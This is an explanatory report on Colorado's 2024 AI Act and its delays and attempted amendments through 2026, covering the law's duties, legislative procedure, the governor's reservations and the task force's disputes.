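# Delays and failed amendments to the Colorado AI Act, 2024 to 2026

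## What the 2024 law required and how a Colorado law is changed

The Colorado AI Act was a state law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Its text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) (the 2024 act), placed duties on businesses that make or use such systems, starting on February 1, 2026. The state never enforced those duties. Legislators first moved the start to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, they passed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) (the 2026 act), whose duties begin on January 1, 2027.

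The main events ran as follows.

- May 8, 2024: The House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate gave its final approval 28 to 7, according to the official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
- May 17, 2024: Governor Jared Polis signed the act while asking for changes to it.
- August 2024 to January 2025: The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, a body created by statute, met to look for changes that the sides could accept.
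- May 2025: Senate Bill 25-318, which would have amended the act, failed. So did a last attempt to delay the start.
- August 21 to 26, 2025: Legislators met in special session with four AI bills before them and, as LexBlog (2025) reported, could not agree on compromise language. They passed a delay instead.
- August 28, 2025: Polis signed the delay, according to the law firm Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).
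- October 2025: Polis convened the Colorado AI Policy Working Group, a different body from the task force.
- March 17, 2026: The working group released a replacement text, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026).
- April 27, 2026: A federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the 2024 act. The AI company xAI had challenged it on constitutional grounds, with the US Department of Justice on its side, as the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) recounts.
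- May 2026: Legislators introduced the 2026 act on May 1 and passed it by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, votes given in the public radio station KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, CBS News (2026) reported.
- August to October 2026: The attorney general's office proposed rules under the new act in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). It issued a revised draft on October 6 and set a hearing for October 26, dates that appear in a business lobby's response, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.
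- December 2026: Businesses had until January 1, 2027 to prepare for the new duties. In late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, described the 2024 act as "never implemented".

### What the 2024 act covered

The act's main duties applied only to a "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. The General Assembly defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, at what cost or on what terms a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

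The law's reach depended mostly on its definition of "substantial factor". A factor qualified if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it was capable of altering the outcome. The last condition was easy to meet, since even a score that a manager considered and then overruled could still satisfy it. The definition also included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a person that somebody used as a basis for the decision. The act could therefore cover a system even when a human made the final choice.

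The act's definition of high-risk systems excluded those intended for a narrow procedural task, and those that look for patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment. It also excluded calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters and similar tools, along with chatbots under a use policy that forbids discriminatory or harmful content, but only if they did not make, and were not a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. Tools that met this condition were not high-risk in the first place, so this second list exempted very little, though it offered reassurance.

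The act's definitions could cover generative systems such as ChatGPT as well as predictive ones. An employer who pasted résumés into a general chatbot, asked for a ranking and hired the top-ranked candidates would have been using AI-generated recommendations as a basis for an employment decision. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), however, published an analysis that described the act as covering predictive systems but not generative ones.

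The act addressed algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people on the basis of a protected trait. The traits included age, disability, race, religion, sex, national origin, reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English. Impact requires no intent, so a résumé screener that rejected older applicants at a higher rate could fall under the definition if the disparity was unlawful, even if nobody meant to exclude them. Polis objected in particular to the lack of an intent requirement. The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias and the use of a system to increase diversity by widening an applicant pool.

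### Reasonable care and the developer's paperwork

The act applied to developers (businesses that make or substantially modify an AI system) and deployers (businesses or agencies that use a high-risk system). Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers, unlike deployers, had this duty only for the intended and contracted uses of their products.

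Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, not a guarantee of results, and a business cannot easily know in advance whether it has met it. The act addressed this with a rebuttable presumption. If a business took the steps listed in the statute and any in the attorney general's rules, a court hearing a case under the act would presume that the business had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The steps were also mandatory, so a company that skipped them broke the law as well as losing the presumption.

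For a developer the steps consisted mainly of disclosure to its customers. It had to give each deployer:

- a general statement of the system's foreseeable uses and of its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- high-level summaries of the types of training data, and the measures used to check data sources for bias;
- the system's purpose, benefits, intended outputs and known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
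- an account of how the developer had tested the system and tried to reduce those risks;
- instructions on how a person should use and monitor it, and how not to use it.

A developer also had to give deployers, as far as feasible, the information they needed for their own impact assessments, and to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned from testing that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, it had at most 90 days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers of the risk. The same deadline applied if it received a credible report from a deployer that the system had caused such discrimination. Developers did not have to reveal trade secrets in any of these disclosures.

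The act also placed a developer's duties on anyone, including a customer, who made an "intentional and substantial modification" to a system, meaning a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. It exempted changes that came from a system's continued learning if the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation covered them.

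### A 60-person employer under the 2024 act

For example, a Colorado firm with 60 full-time employees might buy software that ranks job applicants and makes a recommendation about each one, then use the ranking to choose whom to interview. The software is high-risk because employment is one of the eight fields and the ranking is a substantial factor in the decision. The firm is therefore a deployer, and the vendor is the developer. The law was first due to take effect on February 1, 2026, and later on June 30, 2026.

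| When | What the firm would have had to do |
|---|---|
| By the start date | Adopt a risk management policy and program; review the software for algorithmic discrimination; post a public statement on its website |
| From the start date, at least once a year | Complete an impact assessment; repeat the discrimination review |
| Within 90 days after a substantial modification becomes available | Complete a new impact assessment |
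| Before deciding on an applicant | Notify the applicant that the software will make the decision or be a substantial factor in it |
| After rejecting an applicant | Give reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and a chance to appeal |
| Within 90 days of discovering that the software has discriminated | Notify the attorney general |
| Within 90 days of a request from the attorney general | Hand over the policy, assessments and records |
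| For at least three years after last using the software | Keep every impact assessment and its records |

The risk management program had to name the principles, processes and staff that the firm would use to find and reduce discrimination. It also had to be reasonable in light of a recognized standard. The statute named two: the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard. What was reasonable also depended on the firm's size and complexity, so a court could have expected less of a firm with 60 employees than of one with 6,000.

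An impact assessment was a written review of a single system. It had to cover the software's purpose and benefits, any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, the categories of input data, the outputs, and the performance measures. It also had to describe what the firm told applicants, how it monitored the software once in use, and any of its own data it had used to customize the product. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and a firm could use an assessment done for another law if it was reasonably similar. The law did not make clear whether the first assessment of software already in use was due on the start date or within the following year, so a cautious employer would have had it ready by the start date.

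The notices may have been the larger burden for a firm of this size. Before each decision, the firm had to give the applicant a plain-language description of the software, its purpose, the nature of the decision and the firm's contact details. After a rejection, it had to state the principal reasons, including how and how much the software had contributed, and the type and source of the data it had processed. If 300 people applied for five posts, the firm would have to send 295 of these statements. Each rejected applicant could also appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The act waived the appeal only where it would not be in the applicant's interest, for instance where delay could endanger life, and this exception would rarely help an employer.

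A buyer of ranking software seldom knows what data trained it or how the developer tested it for bias, so the act required an impact assessment only "to the extent reasonably known by or available to the deployer". The developer's documentation was supposed to supply the rest.

A smaller firm had an easier time. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees did not need the risk program, the impact assessment, the annual review or the website statement, provided that it met several conditions for as long as it used the system:

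- It did not train the system on its own data, and any continued learning drew on data from elsewhere.
- It used the system only for the purposes that the developer had disclosed.
- It made available to consumers any impact assessment that the developer had supplied, if that assessment held substantially the information that the act required.

The threshold counted full-time equivalents, so a firm with 60 employees, half of them working half-time, would have counted as 45 and could have qualified. A 20-person company that trained the software on its own past hires would not have qualified. The exemption covered only those duties, so a small employer would still have had to use reasonable care, give notice before a decision, provide reasons and a chance for correction and appeal afterwards, and make the required report to the attorney general.

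The law also counted insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms, and banks and credit unions if their regulators examined them under equivalent standards. Any business that offered an AI system intended to interact with consumers, even one that wasn't high-risk, had to make sure consumers knew they were dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

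### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. NAAG put the penalties at up to $20,000 per violation. If a court had counted each applicant as a separate violation, the 60-person firm could have faced up to $4 million in penalties for 200 missing notices.

The act gave businesses no set period to fix a violation before the attorney general acted (an "opportunity to cure"). It did offer an affirmative defense, which a business could use only once a case was under way. The business had to prove that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 or with an equivalent framework.

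The act did not give individuals a right to sue under it. They could still bring claims under other laws, such as those against employment discrimination, but defendants in those cases could not use the act's presumption of reasonable care or its affirmative defense.

### How a bill passes or dies in Colorado

The Colorado constitution limits the regular session to 120 calendar days, which run from January to early May. A proposal that has not passed by then must wait until the next January unless somebody calls a special session. The 2024 act came close to missing the deadline. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session ended. The General Assembly's record of those weeks shows every stage a bill must clear.

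A bill goes first to a committee, which hears testimony, amends the text and votes on whether to send it on. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the 2024 AI bill 3 to 2. On second reading, the whole chamber debates and amends the bill. The Senate postponed this stage on three successive days before completing it on May 2. Third reading is the final recorded vote, and the Senate passed the bill 23 to 11 on May 3. In the House, a committee advanced the bill 7 to 4 on May 4, and the full chamber completed second reading on May 7 and third reading on May 8. Because the House had changed the text, the Senate had to accept the changes and pass the bill again, which it did that same day, the last of the session.

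A committee can also vote to "postpone indefinitely", which in practice kills the bill for that session. Sponsors sometimes request this themselves when they lack the votes. The Colorado General Assembly's legislative summary *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that three 2026 bills to restrict police access to identifying data ended this way.

Legislators can also rewrite a bill with a strike-below amendment, which deletes everything under the enacting clause (the "Be it enacted" formula that opens every bill) and inserts new text. In the 2024 act's first committee, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) replaced the whole printed bill this way. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered any system that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful differential treatment or impact. The signed version is narrower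 because the use of the system has to result in that treatment or impact. A strike-below is valuable late in a session because it lets legislators reuse a bill that has already cleared some stages, but the new text must still fit the subject expressed in the bill's title.

The constitution requires a bill's second and third readings to fall on different days, so a bill that has not cleared second reading in its second chamber by the end of day 119 cannot pass. A new bill needs at least three days to get through both chambers. Skipping the full reading of a bill requires unanimous consent, so a single opponent can use up time late in a session by insisting that a long bill be read in full.

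After the legislature passes a bill, the governor may sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. A clause at the end of the text determines when the law takes effect. A safety clause declares the act necessary for the immediate preservation of the public peace, health or safety. It allows the act to take effect at once and prevents voters from petitioning for a referendum on it. The 2024 act had a safety clause, so the official record gives its effective date as May 17, 2024, even though the duties on businesses were set to begin later. The attorney general could have begun writing rules that month.

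An act without a safety clause cannot take effect until 90 days after the session ends, and during that time opponents may gather signatures for a referendum. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which delayed the 2024 act, had a petition clause instead of a safety clause. The special session ended on August 26, 2025, so the delay took effect on November 25, about two months before the February date it replaced. A successful petition would have suspended the delay until the November 2026 election and left the February date in place.

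Legislators had less time in 2026. The session ended in mid-May, and acts without a safety clause took effect on August 12 (Colorado General Assembly, *2026 Digest*, 2026), six weeks after the 2024 act's duties were due to start. Legislators put a safety clause in the 2026 act, but they used immediate effect mainly for the attorney general's rulemaking and an appropriation. They set the repeal of the old provisions for January 1, 2027, and did not change the June 30 date in those provisions. Read literally, the 2026 act left the 2024 duties in law for the second half of 2026. KUNC nonetheless reported that the act moved the start date from June to January, and the court order of April 27 had already stopped enforcement. LawFuel (2026), a legal news site, reported that the stay covers both acts and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

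The governor can call the legislature into special session between regular sessions. The constitution limits the session to the subjects that the governor names in the proclamation, known as the call. Two-thirds of the members of each chamber can also convene a special session, limited to the subjects in their request. When the governor convenes the session, members can introduce a bill on artificial intelligence only if the call includes that subject. The governor then has no further control over what legislators write until a bill arrives for signature, and they may send none.

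## Signing the law on a promise to amend it, May and June 2024

The bill that Senator Rodriguez introduced in April 2024 borrowed heavily from one by James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. The two senators had got to know each other through work on data privacy, and both sat on the steering committee of a bipartisan group of state legislators trying to develop common definitions for AI bills. They hoped to pass matching laws that other states or Congress could use as a template.

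Some of the bill's wording seems to have come from industry. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, told Colorado's Senate Judiciary Committee on April 24 that key parts of the bill matched, almost word for word, model legislation from Workday, a maker of human resources software. Workday told The Colorado Sun (2024) that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Both accounts can be true if the text reached Colorado through Maroney's bill.

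Lobbyists on both sides used the Connecticut bill to argue for changes to Colorado's. BSA (2024), a trade association for business software companies, asked the committee to follow a Connecticut draft released the day before. That would have removed a section on general-purpose AI models and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. CDT pointed to Connecticut's wider definition of "substantial factor", which covered any use of AI that could alter a decision. The signed act included the wider definition and omitted the section on general-purpose models, but kept the reporting duty.

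Connecticut's Senate passed its AI bill 24 to 12 along party lines on April 24, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). Newsday (2024) reported that Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, feared the bill would stifle innovation and make the state an outlier. House Speaker Matt Ritter told Connecticut Public (2024) that he was "stuck between" Senator Maroney and the governor. The bill died on May 7 after Lamont said he would veto it. Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* noted that the Colorado House advanced its own version that night.

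Rodriguez now had to drop his bill or go ahead without a partner state. TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reported that the Polis administration had been urging him to turn it into a task force. He also had few outspoken allies. Of the 17 witnesses that the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists for the House committee hearing on May 4, one supported the bill, eleven wanted amendments, four opposed it and one was neutral. The opponents included the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the state AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions. The neutral witness came from the Department of Law, the attorney general's agency, which had worried that the bill had too few guardrails.

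He pressed on, and the bill passed on May 8. In the House, 39 Democrats and 2 Republicans voted for it, and 6 Democrats and 16 Republicans voted against it, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). TSS Colorado reported that one Democrat and six Republicans opposed it in the Senate.

### Veto, signature or neither

The bill reached Polis on May 13. The Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill* reported that he had until June 7 to act on it.

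Several trade groups wanted a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for one on May 7, a day before final passage, arguing that nobody had studied which harms existing law failed to cover. Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, suggested strengthening Colorado's existing laws on discrimination, fair housing and equal pay, so that the same protections would apply whether or not a business used software. But Axios' *Colorado attorney general backs AI bill that governor may veto* (2024) reported the day before the signing that Attorney General Phil Weiser supported the bill.

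A veto would probably have held, because the legislature had adjourned and the bill's 41 House votes were three short of the two-thirds needed for an override. But Rodriguez could have reintroduced the bill in January. Letting it become law unsigned would have had the same legal effect as signing, without the endorsement. Polis may have expected more cooperation on amendments from a sponsor whose bill he had signed, though that is an inference from what he did next.

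The start date of February 1, 2026 made signing easier because it put more than 20 months between the signature and the first duty on any business. When the session ended, Polis told reporters that this would leave "ample time for any improvements". Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) quotes his signing letter, which called the guardrails, the long timeline and the bill's limitations "adequate for me to sign this legislation today".

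MultiState, a government relations firm, thought the start date might be the law's most important provision because it gave legislators two sessions to change the law. The second session would open in January 2026, only weeks before the duties began, so in practice they had one full regular session, in 2025.

### The objections in the signing letter

Polis signed the law on May 17 "with reservations" and explained them in a letter to the General Assembly. The think tank R Street Institute's attack on the law, *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, said the letter could almost have been a veto notice.

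Polis objected that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked legislators to reexamine the idea before 2026. He overstated the contrast. Since the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, American employers have faced liability, whatever their intent, for hiring tests that screen out a protected group at a higher rate and that they cannot justify by the needs of the job. The 2024 act also covered only "unlawful" differential impact. Its duty to look for such effects in advance was more novel. R Street endorsed Polis's objection but also argued that regulators should focus on the outcomes of algorithms, which is close to what Polis opposed.

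Polis also complained of a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers" with "narrow exceptions for small deployers". "All" is an overstatement, since most duties applied only to high-risk systems. But the complaint was fair for businesses that used such systems, as the 60-person employer's list of tasks suggests.

He also worried that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and deter competition. Matching laws in Colorado and Connecticut would have partly addressed that concern, but only Colorado had passed one. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, an industry group, told TSS Colorado that the state could remain alone in regulating AI this way, even with the long lead time before the law took effect.

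Polis preferred a federal remedy. Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law* quotes him as writing that protecting consumers from discriminatory AI was "better considered and applied by the federal government", so that Congress could "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens". Preempting state law means overriding it, so Polis was asking Congress to displace at least part of the statute he was signing. If Congress did nothing, he wanted the legislature to amend the act in line with evidence-based recommendations. He seems to have kept his preference for federal action. The Reason Foundation noted reports in 2025 that he supported a proposed national moratorium on state AI regulation.

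### Too broad for industry, too weak for consumer groups

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, wrote to Polis the day before he signed, arguing that the act's definition of AI could describe all software. One written submission to the Senate committee made the same point using the example of a toaster, which "infers" from the position of a knob how long to heat the bread. The definition's breadth mattered less than these critics suggested, because a toaster makes no consequential decisions and so could not be high-risk.

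Makers of general-purpose tools had a harder problem. Logan Cerkovnik, chief executive of the Denver company Thumper.ai, planned to offer large language models and wondered whether to stop banks from uploading loan applications and employers from uploading résumés. He feared that a customer might misuse the tool and blame his company. The act limited a developer's duty of care to intended and contracted uses, which would have helped him, but no court had interpreted that limit. Eli Wood, founder of the software company Black Flag Design, worried about bias that small firms inherit from the open-source models they build on. He thought the law should target the large companies that create generative models.

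The Colorado Technology Association also objected to the right of appeal. It argued that rejected applicants cannot tell whether an algorithm discriminated, so they would appeal a decision "simply because it was adverse". The act did let people appeal an adverse consequential decision without alleging discrimination. Consumer advocates could reply that people who cannot see how the software works cannot make a specific allegation at the outset.

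Industry was divided over the act. Workday congratulated Polis and called it "a critical first step", but agreed that it could be improved. Beth Rudden, chief executive of Bast AI, told The Gazette that the bill was a "pragmatic and necessary measure".

Consumer groups thought the act was too weak. Matt Scherer, CDT's senior policy counsel, criticized its "very weak enforcement provisions", its "way too broad" small-business exemption and a trade-secret exemption that he thought companies could abuse. He still considered the act as good as he could have hoped for, given that it grew out of an industry model. CDT had asked the Senate committee to let individuals sue, because it doubted that overstretched public lawyers could enforce the law alone. Consumer Reports wanted legislators to close the exception for a "narrow procedural task", an undefined term that a company might apply to screening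 résumés. It also objected that companies could decide for themselves what counted as a trade secret, and so hide evidence of discrimination.

Like Polis, Consumer Reports saw the months before February 2026 as time to amend the act, but it wanted amendments that would strengthen it.

### The letter of June 13

In early June about 200 technology executives and investors wrote to state officials about the act. The signers included Brad Feld and David Cohen, who had founded the startup investor Techstars with Polis, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Another was Dan Caruso, the founding chief executive of the telecom company Zayo, who said he had learned of the bill only after it became law, when confused investors and companies began contacting him. He gave the example of a grocery store that might face reporting duties because its cash register used AI to scan goods. That example was probably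 wrong, since adding up a grocery bill is not a consequential decision under the act, but confusion among investors could still do harm.

Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez answered on June 13 with a public letter to "innovators, consumers, and all those interested in the AI space". They promised to begin revising the act at once, alongside the task force the legislature had set up. Two of the three had backed the bill in May, and Rodriguez was its author. His two House co-sponsors, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, did not sign. The letter listed five intended changes.

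| Intended change | What it would have removed from the 2024 act |
|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of AI systems to "the most high-risk" ones, in line with federal measures and other states' frameworks | Coverage of some systems that the act treated as high-risk; the signers did not specify which |
| Focus on developers rather than smaller companies that use AI inside third-party software | Some or all of those companies' duties, such as risk programs, impact assessments and annual reviews, and perhaps their notices to consumers |
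| Replace "proactive disclosure" with investigations by the attorney general after the fact | Reports of discrimination to the attorney general and statements on websites; perhaps also developers' documentation and notices to consumers |
| Define the right of appeal as an appeal to the attorney general | The right to appeal to the business that made the decision, with human review where feasible |
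| Consider other measures to welcome innovation, especially for early-stage companies | Nothing specific, though it left room for further exemptions |

The proposed change to appeals would have replaced the right with a different one, though the signers described it as "making clear" what the right meant. Under the act, a rejected tenant could ask the landlord to have a person review the application. Under the change, the tenant would instead complain to the attorney general, whose investigation might lead to a penalty for the landlord months later without getting the tenant the apartment. The signers also mentioned complaints to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission, but described those as a right consumers already had.

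The shift away from disclosure would also have weakened enforcement. CDT had told the Senate committee that people often do not know AI is evaluating them, and an attorney general who waits for complaints will receive few from people who have no reason to suspect that software was involved.

Moving duties from smaller deployers to developers posed a different problem, which BSA had raised in April on behalf of software makers. A developer can describe its training data, but it usually cannot see how a customer uses the product or what complaints the customer receives. If smaller deployers had no duties, there might be nobody checking for discrimination that arose from how they used the product.

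The list did not include liability without intent, which Polis had objected to in May. But the signers wrote that they "remain open to delays in the implementation of this law" so that Colorado's rules could match those of other states. Rodriguez had argued against delay while promoting the bill. Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024) quoted him as saying of AI, "Every year we delay it, the more engrained it becomes."

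Scherer told The Colorado Sun that the changes would "completely neuter the law", and complained that officials had proposed them before the task force, which included labor and consumer members, had met. He predicted that labor and consumer groups would strongly oppose them. Doug Johnson of the Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, wanted to go further than the five changes and said he looked forward to working with policymakers on "repealing SB 205". Caruso called the letter "the first step of the process", with amendments to follow early the next year.

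### What the promise did to each side's incentives

How the promise affected preparation and bargaining largely has to be inferred. A company deciding in mid-2024 whether to build a compliance program knew that the governor, the attorney general and the bill's author all wanted to change its obligations. Work on impact assessments or an appeals process might be wasted, especially for a smaller deployer that the revision was supposed to relieve. It probably made sense to list the AI systems the company used, which would help under almost any version of the law, and to put off the expensive steps. But ignoring the act altogether was risky, because the promise had no legal force and nobody had yet written the amending bill.

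It also gave industry a reason to ask for more, because the five changes were on offer before formal negotiations began and lobbyists could treat them as a starting point. Consumer groups could expect any amending bill to start from a list they disliked, whereas the act would take effect as written if no bill passed. They therefore had a reason to oppose amendments unless they got something in return, such as stronger enforcement.

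The same deadline should have pushed businesses to compromise, because they would have to comply in February 2026 if talks failed. The three officials probably weakened that pressure by saying they were open to delay, since a business that expected a postponement had less reason to accept a deal it disliked.

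## The task force that sorted the disagreements, August 2024 to February 2025

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) created the task force that Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez mentioned in their June letter. Polis signed the bill on June 6, a week before the letter, according to Plural Policy's *HB 24-1468* (2024). Some accounts wrongly credit the governor with creating the task force. He filled six of its 26 seats and legislative leaders filled 18. The last two went to the attorney general and the state's chief information officer, or people they chose.

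Under the statute, the task force was to make recommendations on ten issues, including definitions, notices to consumers, numerical measures of algorithmic discrimination, and facial recognition, the subject of the task force it replaced. The statute does not mention the 2024 act, but in practice the members worked mainly on how to revise that act.

### Members and meetings

Rodriguez chaired the task force, and House Speaker Julie McCluskie (2024) named Representative Titone vice chair. Two Republicans, Senator Mark Baisley and Representative Ron Weinberg, held the seats reserved for the minority party. The statute assigned other seats to labor, civil liberties and disability groups, developers, deployers, small businesses, academics, schools and police, among others.

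Many members represented organizations with a stake in the outcome. The Colorado Chamber (2024) announced that Polis had appointed its president, Loren Furman. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, Matt Scherer of CDT, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Anaya Robinson of the state ACLU also had seats. Their organizations helped write the competing proposals that the task force then had to reconcile. The task force therefore worked more like a negotiation than an expert panel, and the statute gave it no voting rule for settling disputes.

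It met six times, one more than the statute required. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists what each meeting covered:

- August 29, 2024: the task force's charge, procedures and future meetings.
- September 16: a law professor on definitions of AI, the Future of Privacy Forum (a nonprofit) on the act and other states' laws, and BSA on regulation.
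- October 21: technology companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, several startups, and speakers from the ACLU, CDT and Brown University.
- November 13: the state's technology and economic development offices and the attorney general's office.
- December 20: proposals from three business associations, then from public-interest groups.
- January 31, 2025: discussion of the recommendations.

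The two sides first filed their proposed wording for the December meeting. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Agenda* (2024) for that day gave each side an hour, plus 90 minutes for discussion. The report was due on February 1, so the members had six weeks and one more meeting to reconcile the texts.

### The four categories in the report

The report sorted the proposed changes by how hard agreement would be.

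| Category | Issues listed as examples |
|---|---|
| Apparent consensus | None named |
| Consensus achievable with more time | Which decisions count as consequential; the lists of exemptions; the documentation developers give deployers; when deployers must do impact assessments |
| Consensus dependent on changes to several sections | The definition of algorithmic discrimination; the definition of intentional and substantial modification; when companies must give information to the attorney general; deployers' risk management programs |
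| Firm disagreement | Substantial factor; the duty of care; the small-business exemption; an opportunity to cure; trade secrets; the right to appeal; the scope of the attorney general's rules and potentially the start date |

The members described the first category as a "handful of relatively minor proposed changes" and recommended adopting them unless somebody strongly objected. The privacy newsletter Byte Back pointed out that the members did not identify any of these changes.

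In the second category, the sides agreed that a problem existed but not on how to fix it. The main industry text was a marked-up copy of the act in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. It limited covered employment decisions to hiring, promotion, termination and pay. This would have been clearer than the act's phrase "an employment opportunity", but might have left out software that assigns shifts. The associations also wanted to exempt "internal business operations tools" and systems that perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. An employer could have argued that screening résumés was preparatory. The associations wanted to cap impact assessments at one a year, whereas public-interest groups wanted each assessment to cover more, including whether a system works and whether it might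 violate labor law.

The task force explained how each issue in the third category depended on another. If impact assessments came at fixed intervals, nobody would need to settle which modifications trigger a new one. Changes to the risk management program made more sense alongside changes to the assessments, since both concern how a deployer looks for discrimination. Whether some groups would agree to reduce reports to the attorney general might depend on what companies told consumers.

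Agreement on the definition of algorithmic discrimination depended on what businesses had to do about it. The three associations wanted it to mean a violation of existing anti-discrimination law. Senate Bill 25-318, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, later took the same approach. Consumer groups might have accepted that definition if the act banned such violations outright, but they had less reason to accept it if a business could defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

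A January 30 draft of the Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025) still listed trade secrets, the attorney general's rules and the start date among the issues on which consensus seemed achievable. After the next day's meeting, the members moved all three to the category of firm disagreement.

### What counts as a substantial factor

In a redline on file with the Colorado General Assembly, BSA proposed that AI output should count as a substantial factor only if it actually altered the outcome of a decision, not if it was only capable of doing so. A score that a hiring manager read and then disregarded would no longer have counted. BSA also wanted to limit high-risk systems to those specifically designed, or intentionally and substantially modified, to make consequential decisions. The three associations also wanted to revise the substantial-factor test, but marked their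 proposal as "pending further review".

BSA's test would have been hard to apply because showing that a score altered a decision requires knowing what the manager would have decided without it, and usually only the employer can say.

The Public Interest Coalition, made up of thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups, opposed any narrowing. In its slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, the coalition argued that a narrower definition, such as "controlling factor", would "eviscerate" the law, because a company could decide without telling anyone that its software did not qualify, and no outsider would know enough to challenge the decision. The coalition preferred a broader definition and offered two models. A California law covered systems that "assist or replace" human discretion and materially affect people, and a Texas bill covered any factor intended "to be considered solely or with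 other criteria".

The coalition cited New York City's law on AI hiring tools, which applies only to tools that replace or dominate human decision-making. Researchers had found that employers almost entirely ignored it. The coalition acknowledged that the city's enforcement was also weak, so the example does not show how much the law's definition contributed. An employer that disclosed nothing might also have had no tool covered by the law, though outsiders could not easily check.

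### Reasonable care or a ban

The three associations proposed two changes to the duty of reasonable care. The first would have limited the duty to known risks, excluding those that were only reasonably foreseeable, which would have given companies less reason to look for unknown risks. The second would have made the presumption of reasonable care conclusive, so that a business that met the statute's requirements would be "deemed to have used reasonable care". The attorney general could then no longer have argued that a company had met those requirements but still been careless.

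The coalition wanted to replace the duty of care with a ban on selling or using discriminatory AI decision systems. It argued that American law prohibits discrimination no matter how careful the offender was, and that a duty of care would hold software to a laxer standard than people. It added that a single biased system could violate the rights of thousands of people.

The difference matters most for a business that did everything the statute required but still used a résumé screener that unlawfully disfavored older applicants. Under the act, it would probably have escaped liability unless the attorney general could show carelessness. Under the associations' text, it would not have been liable, and under the coalition's ban, it would have broken the law. The ban was also furthest from what Polis wanted, since he had objected to regulating results regardless of intent. BSA left the duty and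 the presumption unchanged.

### Small businesses and the chance to fix violations

*Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, the associations' presentation by Mark Champoux (2024), listed small-business exceptions as "subject to further review", and the associations' redline left the threshold at 50 full-time equivalent employees. At the January meeting, some members wanted to extend the exemption to developers, and others warned that this would weaken accountability.

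The coalition thought 50 was far too high compared with the thresholds in other civil rights and labor laws. The federal ban on job discrimination, for example, applies from 15 employees. The coalition also wanted to deny the exemption to small companies that used AI to make decisions about many people. Titone took a similar view and, according to Byte Back, gave the example of Pied Piper, a fictional startup with few employees and millions of users in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. Another member suggested exempting no companies and varying the requirements by company size. That might have satisfied both sides in principle, but they would still have had to agree on the tiers.

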